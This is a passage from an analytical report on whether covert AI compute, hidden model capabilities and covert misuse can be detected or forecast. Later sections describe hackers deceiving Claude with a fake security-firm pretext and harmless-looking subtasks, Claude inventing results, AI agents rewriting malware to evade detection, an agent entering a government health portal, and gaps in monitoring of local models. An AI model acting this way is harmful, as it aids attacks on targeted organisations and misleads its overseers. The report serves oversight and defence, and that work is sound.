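A facility of the smallest size fits in a 12-meter container. Even if every such site had ordinary air-conditioning units, 43% of commercial buildings have them too, so seeing them multiplies the odds that a building is a secret site by at most 2.3. Central chillers multiply the odds by up to about 33, but an analyst choosing among hundreds of thousands of buildings would need far stronger evidence. Cooling towers appear no better on this measure. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers are more revealing at 10,000 H100-equivalents because they stand on the ground in tall rows, whereas a small commercial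 building would have a compact unit on the roof.

Electricity records can also fail to distinguish a data center from other sites. Data centers draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Many ordinary businesses with refrigerators each use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data center. The searcher also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign government could block.

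*Illustration 12: one site among 100,000.* A country has 100,000 buildings that could hold a 10-megawatt data center, and one of them secretly does. A program that scans satellite images flags the secret site, but it also flags 1% of the other buildings, or about 1,000. Electricity records then rule out 98% of these false alarms. That leaves the real site and about 20 others, few enough for inspectors to visit. The second step works this well only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling units and draws steady power, so it could easily look like a data center in both the images and the electricity records.

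Construction is the earliest sign, because builders clear the land and put up the roof long before any chip is running. Free, low-resolution satellite images can show cleared land. After reading that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found a large cleared area there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. But they already knew which county to search. A secret project would not announce its location, and some governments don't publish the building and air-quality permits that help Epoch AI find an address.

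Other traces are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting one. Sensors can detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment, even underground, but only from nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is of limited help because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the facility. Employees may reveal the project, but a small site has few of them.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt threshold?

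Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If someone is hiding sites, the searcher can't rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The satellite threshold comes from a single test of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A classifier that detected half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the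 time.

The test may also overstate how easy large sites are to find, because nobody had tried to hide the ones in the sample. Data centers can usually be recognized by their outdoor cooling fans, but Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious ones, and Epoch AI says that one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

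A detection threshold in megawatts also corresponds to more compute as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by late 2028, or about 23,000 per 10 megawatts. If satellites were no better at spotting cooling towers by then, they could miss sites with nearly three times as much compute as those they could miss now.

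Public efforts to map data centers are improving quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world's AI chips. By December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The other 54% isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI has mostly looked for the largest sites, most of them in the United States. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. For the same reason, the 46% doesn't measure the chance of finding a site whose owner is hiding it.

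Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, which suggests it thinks their current methods fall short.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that tracking AI chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Most data centers do no AI work, so inspecting them all would mostly be wasted effort. The supply chain for AI chips, by contrast, depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits.

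Their other reason is *distributed training*, in which chips at several sites work on the same AI system. If 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 100,000, each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the threshold in Clymer's test. Google had already trained some of its Gemini models across several data centers, though it had fast links between them. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how far the technique will advance, but think that a government determined to break an agreement would accept a 30% higher cost.

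Chip counts are also incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. (These are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world total.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming a company. The rest belonged to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

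A million H100-equivalents is ten times what the leading data centers had in mid-2024, so the limit rules out very little. It also isn't a strict limit, because someone can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or who is using it, and a government could take over chips with known owners. But the untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a single cluster of a million is unlikely.

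Estimates of missing chips depend heavily on guesswork, as estimates of smuggling show. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up allegations, from indictments and news reports, that companies and dealers diverted chips to China in violation of US export controls. The alleged diversions come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. To account for smuggling that nobody noticed, Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of about 350,000, and a 10% rate would imply 2.8 million.

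As a check, Epoch AI made another estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. After discounting doubtful allegations, it got medians of about 530,000 from the diversion cases and 700,000 from the dealers. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped even if one median had been twice the other. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would mean that most smuggled chips have already led to an investigation or indictment, and the high end would mean that most of China's AI compute was smuggled.

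Trade records alone seem to reveal only a small share of diverted AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. A single US indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth were diverted.

A physical count can reveal more. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The count doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so went, and the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China is zero. The public also learns of suspected smuggling later than officials do. In the $2.5 billion case, US officials had put shipments to the suspected front company on hold long before the indictment made the allegations public.

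### A covert project under an agreement

If governments agreed to limit AI and inspect each other's data centers, they could find many more chips than outsiders can now. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal in which the United States and China jointly control new chips and move existing ones to sites that both can inspect. *AI 2040* therefore had to consider how much compute China might hold back.

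A supplement to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate is taken from a reader's quotation of the supplement in the comments on *Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, similarly reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

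The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so even 0.1% to 1.4% of them would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, five times as many as the leading data centers had in mid-2024.

Whether a hidden project has enough compute to be dangerous depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from building a particular system. The AI Futures Project mostly worries about the race. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to go through a period of very rapid AI progress, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If every further factor of ten had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the group's calculations, the hidden project would need more than a decade to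 gain a decisive advantage. But someone who only needed an AI system as capable as the best one of 2024 would have more than enough compute to train it.

All of these figures are the authors' judgments about a deal that doesn't exist. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and they list the topic as needing more research. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high bar, because the United States might have good grounds for suspicion well before it had proof. The 98.5% figure relies on customer records and on inspectors who can enter the sites. Without either, Epoch AI had traced the owners of about 78% of the world's chips.

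### Hidden use of a known data center

A satellite photograph of a data center's cooling towers indicates how much heat its chips could give off, but not what they are computing. The building would look the same from above whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or predicting the weather.

Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips. Epoch AI knows who owns the Google site in Omaha and estimates its power and compute, but lists its user as "speculative". AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. The user may also be in another country. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves those chips out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot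 know how China uses compute unless cloud companies check and report who their customers are.

Even the size of a known site is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and type of its cooling units, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it puts a site at 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true number could easily be 60,000 higher or lower, and that difference is several times the size of a whole site at the detection threshold. Its researchers at first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and got an unrealistic power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

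Someone inside the building could learn more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers and unaccounted use of known ones as separate problems. For known sites, it discusses security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. Most of the technical methods still need years of work. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

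Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power readings alone what a site's chips are doing if its operator is a government trying to mislead inspectors. They are more hopeful about *compute accounting*, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

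*Illustration 13.* Suppose the operator of a site with 200,000 H100-equivalents can account for 95% of its chip-hours over a year. The remaining 5% equals 10,000 H100-equivalents running all year. At 40% of peak speed, they could carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a limit of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. That many chips would pass the lowest limit in a day and a half but would not reach the highest within the year.

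The register would have to be more accurate at a large site than at a small one, because 5% of a large site can be enough for an entire project. Rerunning jobs also requires computers that both governments trust, and Scher and Thiergart think these would be hard to build.

### Hidden capability in a known company

A company can also become much more capable without changing its buildings, so an analyst counting cooling units would see no difference. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. After a year, the same data center could train a system that would previously have needed about three times as many chips.

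Outsiders would have to test the model itself, which they can do only if the company lets them. Even then, they need to know that they have the company's best model and that their tests would reveal the abilities they are looking for. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware to show that the model under test is the one the company trained or deployed. They warn that the science of testing is still too immature to establish many important facts about a model.

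The public learns most of what it knows about unreleased models from the companies that own them, and may learn it late. In June 2026, an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government received the report in September. Such delays can occur partly because a company takes time to discover what its own system did.

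The owner of a hacked computer may notice the intrusion, but if a company has tested a capability only on its own machines, outsiders depend on the company or its employees to tell them about it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for AI companies to publish information about how far they have automated their own research. That is one of the capabilities outsiders would most want to know about, because it could speed up the development of all the others.

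Intelligence services had a similar difficulty with India and Argentina. They usually described the countries' nuclear facilities accurately but couldn't tell what the governments wanted. But a government that has enriched uranium and wants a bomb still has to build one, while a company whose model can already do something dangerous may only need to instruct the model to do it.

### Easier to find than a centrifuge plant?

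For now, a large secret AI project would be much easier to find than a small centrifuge plant. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on about 60 kilowatts, roughly what 60 H100s use. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 170 times as much power and needs correspondingly more cooling.

AI chips are also easier to track than centrifuges. Nobody can make advanced chips largely alone, whereas many countries could build basic centrifuges that way if Kemp is right. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert chip factory infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A hidden AI project therefore has to get its chips from the same few companies as everyone else, and those companies keep sales records.

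In some ways, a secret AI project is harder to detect than a secret nuclear weapons program. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades, but no agency has the right to count the world's AI chips. Highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, so finding it in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a weapons program. Finding 10,000 AI chips there would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because thousands of companies use the same chips for ordinary work and many prefer not to disclose where they keep them.

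The biggest difference is that physics fixes how much enrichment a bomb requires, while the compute needed for an AI system of a given ability keeps falling. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Chips' performance per watt is also rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

*Illustration 14: the site needed for training shrinks.* Training a certain AI system takes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 megawatts of power. If both trends continue and the builders can get the newest chips and algorithms, these requirements change as follows.

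| Years later | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 1 | 33,000 | 21 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 | 4.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 3,700 | 0.9 megawatts |

The site's power demand drops below 10 megawatts in about a year and a half. After three years, it could use the kind of air-cooled chillers that hotels use. A government that had proved it could find such projects would have to prove it again every year or two on a smaller target.

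The trends may slow, and a secret project might not keep up with them. It would probably have older chips, and it might not learn of every new algorithm, although the AI Futures Project expects algorithms to reach covert projects much more easily than chips do. Scher and Thiergart also point out that the same improvements help everyone, so the organizations with the most compute may continue to have the most capable systems. A hidden project trying to match them would have to keep growing, which would keep it visible. A project that needed only a fixed level of ability could wait until reaching it took so little compute that the hardware would fit in an inconspicuous building.

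## Can covert misuse by skilled groups be foreseen?

Forecasters of covert misuse have no list of suspects to start from. An intelligence service looking for secret nuclear programs has about 200 governments to consider, and a president who fears a coup knows which officers command troops near the capital. A group planning covert misuse might be a religious sect, a criminal gang or a foreign spy agency, and the forecaster may never have heard of it. It may need only a few trained people, some rented rooms or computers, and supplies that thousands of honest customers also buy.

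Past cases are little help in forecasting the worst kinds of misuse, because researchers know of only one private group that has made a nerve agent and killed people with it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. Its members had already killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994.

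In April 1994, before the Matsumoto attack, lawyers who opposed Aum warned police in Kanagawa Prefecture that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had been preaching about sarin. But many sects preach about the end of the world, so this was weak evidence that Aum would attack anyone.

After the Matsumoto attack, the local police mainly suspected an innocent resident. But by early August they knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin, according to a review of Takashi Kakimi's 2025 book *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* Kakimi ran the Criminal Affairs Bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time. The police also knew that the victims in Matsumoto included a judge hearing a lawsuit involving the cult. In October a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near an Aum facility by Mount Fuji. On 16 November, 124 days before the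 Tokyo attack, the police laboratory reported traces of sarin in the soil.

Sarin residue has almost no innocent explanation, so the residue was very strong evidence that Aum had made sarin. It was much weaker evidence of an attack in a particular week, because it would have been there whether the cult planned to attack in December, in March or not at all.

The police did not need to know the date of an attack to search the buildings, and they had a search plan by 25 November. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports that senior officials discussed the search for an hour on 15 December and decided it was premature. Kakimi said they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the kidnapping cases that were to justify the search. They also feared for their officers' lives at a sarin plant. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment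 for a large raid, but had no case of their own against the cult until its members abducted a man in the capital on 28 February. The Kobe earthquake in January further delayed the search, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

Outsiders could have worked out much of this from the press. Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was collecting material on Aum at the time, recalls that the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the sarin traces on its front page on 1 January. Later that month, the American weapons expert Kyle Olson wrote in a Japanese magazine that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to poison gas, and predicted that the Matsumoto attackers would strike next on a larger stage. His article, which appeared 62 days before the attack, was right about the method and the likely place but gave no date.

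Even so, the police "didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). Yet the day before the attack, the army had trained police officers to use several thousand borrowed gas masks and protective suits, according to another Los Angeles Times report. The police had prepared for sarin in the buildings they planned to search, but the cult released it on the subway.

The police had planned to search those buildings on 22 March. One officer on the case believed that Aum attacked two days earlier to create a diversion. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so the cult may have learned of the plan from them. A weekly magazine had also reported on 16 March that a showdown looked imminent, although it did not expect the raid until early May. Aum may therefore have had a more specific warning of the raid than the police had of the attack.

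Foreign governments knew much less. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that no US law enforcement or intelligence agency had considered Aum dangerous before the Tokyo attack, although the cult operated fairly openly in several countries. The agencies were concentrating on state weapons programs. Some American companies grew suspicious of Aum's attempted purchases and dropped the sales. Each company had only a weak clue, but several clues together might have amounted to a warning if someone had collected them.

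Most of the strong evidence against Aum came from investigating its first attack. A group that needed only one attack would not have given the police nine months to gather such evidence.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s while secretly expanding its own program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. Western governments suspected that the program existed but greatly underestimated its size. Satellite photographs of the buildings were weak evidence because a laboratory that studies dangerous microbes for a weapon can look just like one that studies them for a vaccine when seen from above.

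Better evidence came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Natural outbreaks do begin that way, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers were finally able to visit the city and show that the victims had been downwind of the site.

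The program's secrecy ended mainly because of defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek later said the organization had employed more than 30,000 people. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by that many people has roughly an 80% chance of coming out within 15 years, but a small group is far less likely to produce a defector.

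Pasechnik revealed a program that had existed for about 15 years, which is different from predicting an attack. He could describe what the institutes were making, but he would have had little idea whether any Soviet leader would ever order its use.

### An espionage campaign that AI mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model Claude to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

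The hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. These tactics worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went undetected.

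Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. But the percentage measures effort, and people still made the most important decisions, choosing the targets and which stolen data to keep. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check what it reported.

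Several outside security researchers doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the report gave them nothing to check, since it named no victims and listed none of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack. Anthropic had the logs and may well be right, but it had a commercial interest in the story, because the report urged defenders to use AI more.

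Anthropic wrote that its tests had shown AI systems' hacking abilities doubling in six months, and that it had expected them to keep improving. In Davis's terms, that forecast was strategic warning. But Anthropic did not foresee the campaign itself, and it learned of GTG-1002 only when the attack was under way. The hackers had chosen their first targets before they typed anything that Claude's logs could record. Detection came too late for the handful of targets already breached, but it could still serve as a very specific warning for any that the hackers had not yet broken into.

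*Illustration 15: a thousand harmless requests.* Suppose each request a hacking group makes is only 1% more likely to come from an attacker than from an honest security tester, a likelihood ratio of 1.01. Ten independent requests multiply the odds that the sender is an attacker by about 1.1, and a thousand multiply them by about 21,000. If the group sends ten requests from each of 100 accounts, each account looks almost innocent, and the provider will see the pattern only if it can link the accounts.

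Real requests are not independent. An honest tester who has sent the first fifty will probably send the next fifty too, so the true ratio would be far below 21,000. But as the example shows, the evidence comes from the attack itself, so a provider is more likely to catch an operation in progress than to foresee it.

### What providers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that criminals, political activists and state groups now worked in much the same way as GTG-1002, and that anyone could download software that does much of the coordination.

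AI makes it harder to identify the attacker. Investigators used to treat a complex, well-run operation as evidence of a state attacker, because few others had enough skilled people. If a lone hacker with AI can run the same operation, the likelihood ratio of that clue falls towards 1. A list of dangerous groups based on past skill would also miss groups that have only just become skilled.

Account records can mislead investigators too. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' AI access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anyone checking who owned the account would have found the company whose key was stolen instead of the attackers.

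A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used AI to check whether security products recognized its malware. If a product did, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer recognized. Anthropic linked the group to more than 20 targeted organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. This account is easier to check than the one about GTG-1002 because Anthropic named the malware and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July.

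Some of these attacks moved so quickly that defenders alerted during the intrusion would have had little time to respond. In one case, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The number of banned accounts is weak evidence of how many attackers there are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines malicious cyber activity from March 2025 to March 2026, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts the company missed, so 832 could be most of them or a small fraction. The September report also describes only a selection of the most notable cases. Those cases may interest investors as well as defenders, since the news station WDBO noted that the company was planning to go public that autumn.

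### Groups that run their own models

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If a group uses a competitor's model for half of its work, each company sees at most half of the operation. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company can see that work, and the model's developer has no account to ban.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, study what outsiders could detect when AI systems escape human control, which leaves many of the same traces as human misuse. They found that when an AI agent runs entirely on its owner's machine, there is no billing relationship and no third party can see what it does. The only outside evidence may be a report from someone the agent has harmed.

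Much of the analysis relies on 14 interviews with experts. Several of them thought local models were a limited threat for now. One, a software engineer, said models on home computers costing less than $5,000 reason poorly. A cybersecurity director said a system comparable to the leading ones needs at least eight to sixteen processors, which would push most users towards a few large cloud companies. He called watching the traffic to those companies "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

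The cost of sixteen chips may stop an amateur, but a spy agency or a successful criminal gang can afford it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect a site once it has about 10,000 chips, roughly 600 times as many. The group needs chips only to run the model, because someone else has already trained it.

AI providers' threat reports cover only attackers who used a service the provider could monitor, and the most careful groups may have avoided such services. A year with few reported cases could mean that fewer groups were misusing AI or that more of them had started running models on their own computers.

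### Can automated alarms find new kinds of misuse?

Security teams have two main ways to spot an attack automatically. They can look for known traces of earlier attacks, or use *anomaly detection*, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. Only anomaly detection could in principle catch a group using a new method.

The experts disagreed about how well anomaly detection works. One security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of trying to flag abnormal behavior automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." He said people who wrote rules for known threats had done better in practice. But the three experts consulted for the chapter on behavior considered anomaly detection the best available way to find unfamiliar threats. One of them added that an advanced system could blend in with normal activity.

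Both views may be right, because neither method works well against a skilled attacker. A group like GTG-20006 can rewrite its malware to avoid leaving the known traces, and a group that imitates an ordinary user may avoid triggering the anomaly alarms.

The same three experts considered timing an unreliable sign of AI use. An AI system can work day and night, but its operator can tell it to work only during office hours. Anthropic cited rates of several operations a second as proof that Claude was working on its own in the GTG-1002 campaign. A more patient group might have hidden that sign by slowing down. The experts thought the output was harder to disguise. A human intruder usually does the minimum, whereas an AI agent may rewrite far more code than the task needs, or use very advanced methods against a trivial target.

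These are the opinions of a few people, and nobody has tested them systematically against real attacks. One expert said that the teams who defend companies' networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it. Until they start recording it, researchers will have little data for measuring how often such alarms are right.

### Forecasts of how likely misuse is

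Some forecasters estimate the overall risk without considering who might attack. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that risk.

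According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts gave these median answers:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
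| The same, but AI companies strengthen their safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's abstract, reports that the researchers then tested existing models and found that they already matched the virologists. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%.

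In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question that also counted outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, even though AI had passed the virology test by then. The two studies surveyed different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts in the first study may have overestimated how much passing the test would matter.

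The 77 forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with access to AI completed all three main tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again, the median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested novices using AI models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a trained group could do with a newer model.

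The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first round, a quarter of the 77 forecasters gave a risk of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers and reports high uncertainty. Parry and colleagues count accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate attacks, so even a perfect answer to their question would not give the rate of misuse.

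*Illustration 16: the chance that a particular person attacks.* Suppose that the whole 0.3% comes from deliberate attacks, and that 30,000 people in the world have the skills to carry one out. If nothing distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so this year. An investigator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to raise the probability for one particular person to 50%.

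A government could still use the 0.3% to decide how much to spend on vaccines or on screening DNA orders, because these measures protect people whoever the attacker is. But it would have trouble checking the figure. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the risk is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore favor the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13.

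Outsiders can't always judge forecasters' reasoning. The organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament, discussed in Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, did not ask for written reasons on the questions about pathogens, because an explanation of how an attack might succeed could help someone carry it out.

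## Do crowds, markets or AI forecasters see what is hidden?

When a panel forecasts the risk of a man-made epidemic, the organizers usually report the median answer. Combining judgments works because people's separate errors partly cancel out, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has. If only the plotters know about a coup, a crowd of outsiders must rely on base rates and public traces. Even a crowd that includes one of the plotters may learn almost nothing from him.

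*Illustration 17: a colonel in the crowd.* A forecasting website asks 1,000 people whether a certain country will have a coup attempt this month. Of these, 999 answer 2%. The other, a colonel who has joined a coup plot, answers 95%. The average rises to 2.1% and the median stays at 2%. If the website took bets instead, the colonel might move the forecast much further by staking his savings.

### What makes amateurs good forecasters

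The best evidence on skilled amateurs comes from a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports that some people were consistently better than others. The better forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to score higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge. Training in probability helped, and teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*.

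The very best forecasters are known as *superforecasters*. A 2015 study found that they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

All of these advantages come from using information that anyone could find better than others do. They should help a forecaster rank countries by coup risk, or notice that a president's new appointments look ominous. They can't help a forecaster foresee a particular plot 300 days ahead if the plotters first thought of it three weeks before acting.

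### Analysts who can read secret reports

Intelligence analysts have more information, and at least one service has let researchers check their forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that one unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Barnes had worked for the secretariat himself. The analysts gave what actually happened a probability above 50% in 94% of cases. Their AUC-ROC was 0.94, compared with about 0.8 for the coup models.

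The questions were very different, though. The uncertainty part of the analysts' Brier score was 0.240, which means the events they forecast happened about 40% or about 60% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right in 60% of cases, so the analysts had real skill. But coup attempts are far rarer, so predicting one takes much stronger evidence. One of the published examples gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which an analyst could estimate without inside information from either government.

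The analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes improved the calibration by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 10% to 0%. That worked well on average, but it would be a dangerous rule for surprise attacks, because a government may take precautions if told that the chance is 10%, but would have no reason to if told that it is 0%.

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them. Accuracy was again very good, and they found no sign that easy topics explained it. They compared forecasts by difficulty, importance and the analyst's experience, but not by whether the forecasts depended on secret sources, so the results don't show how much those sources contributed.

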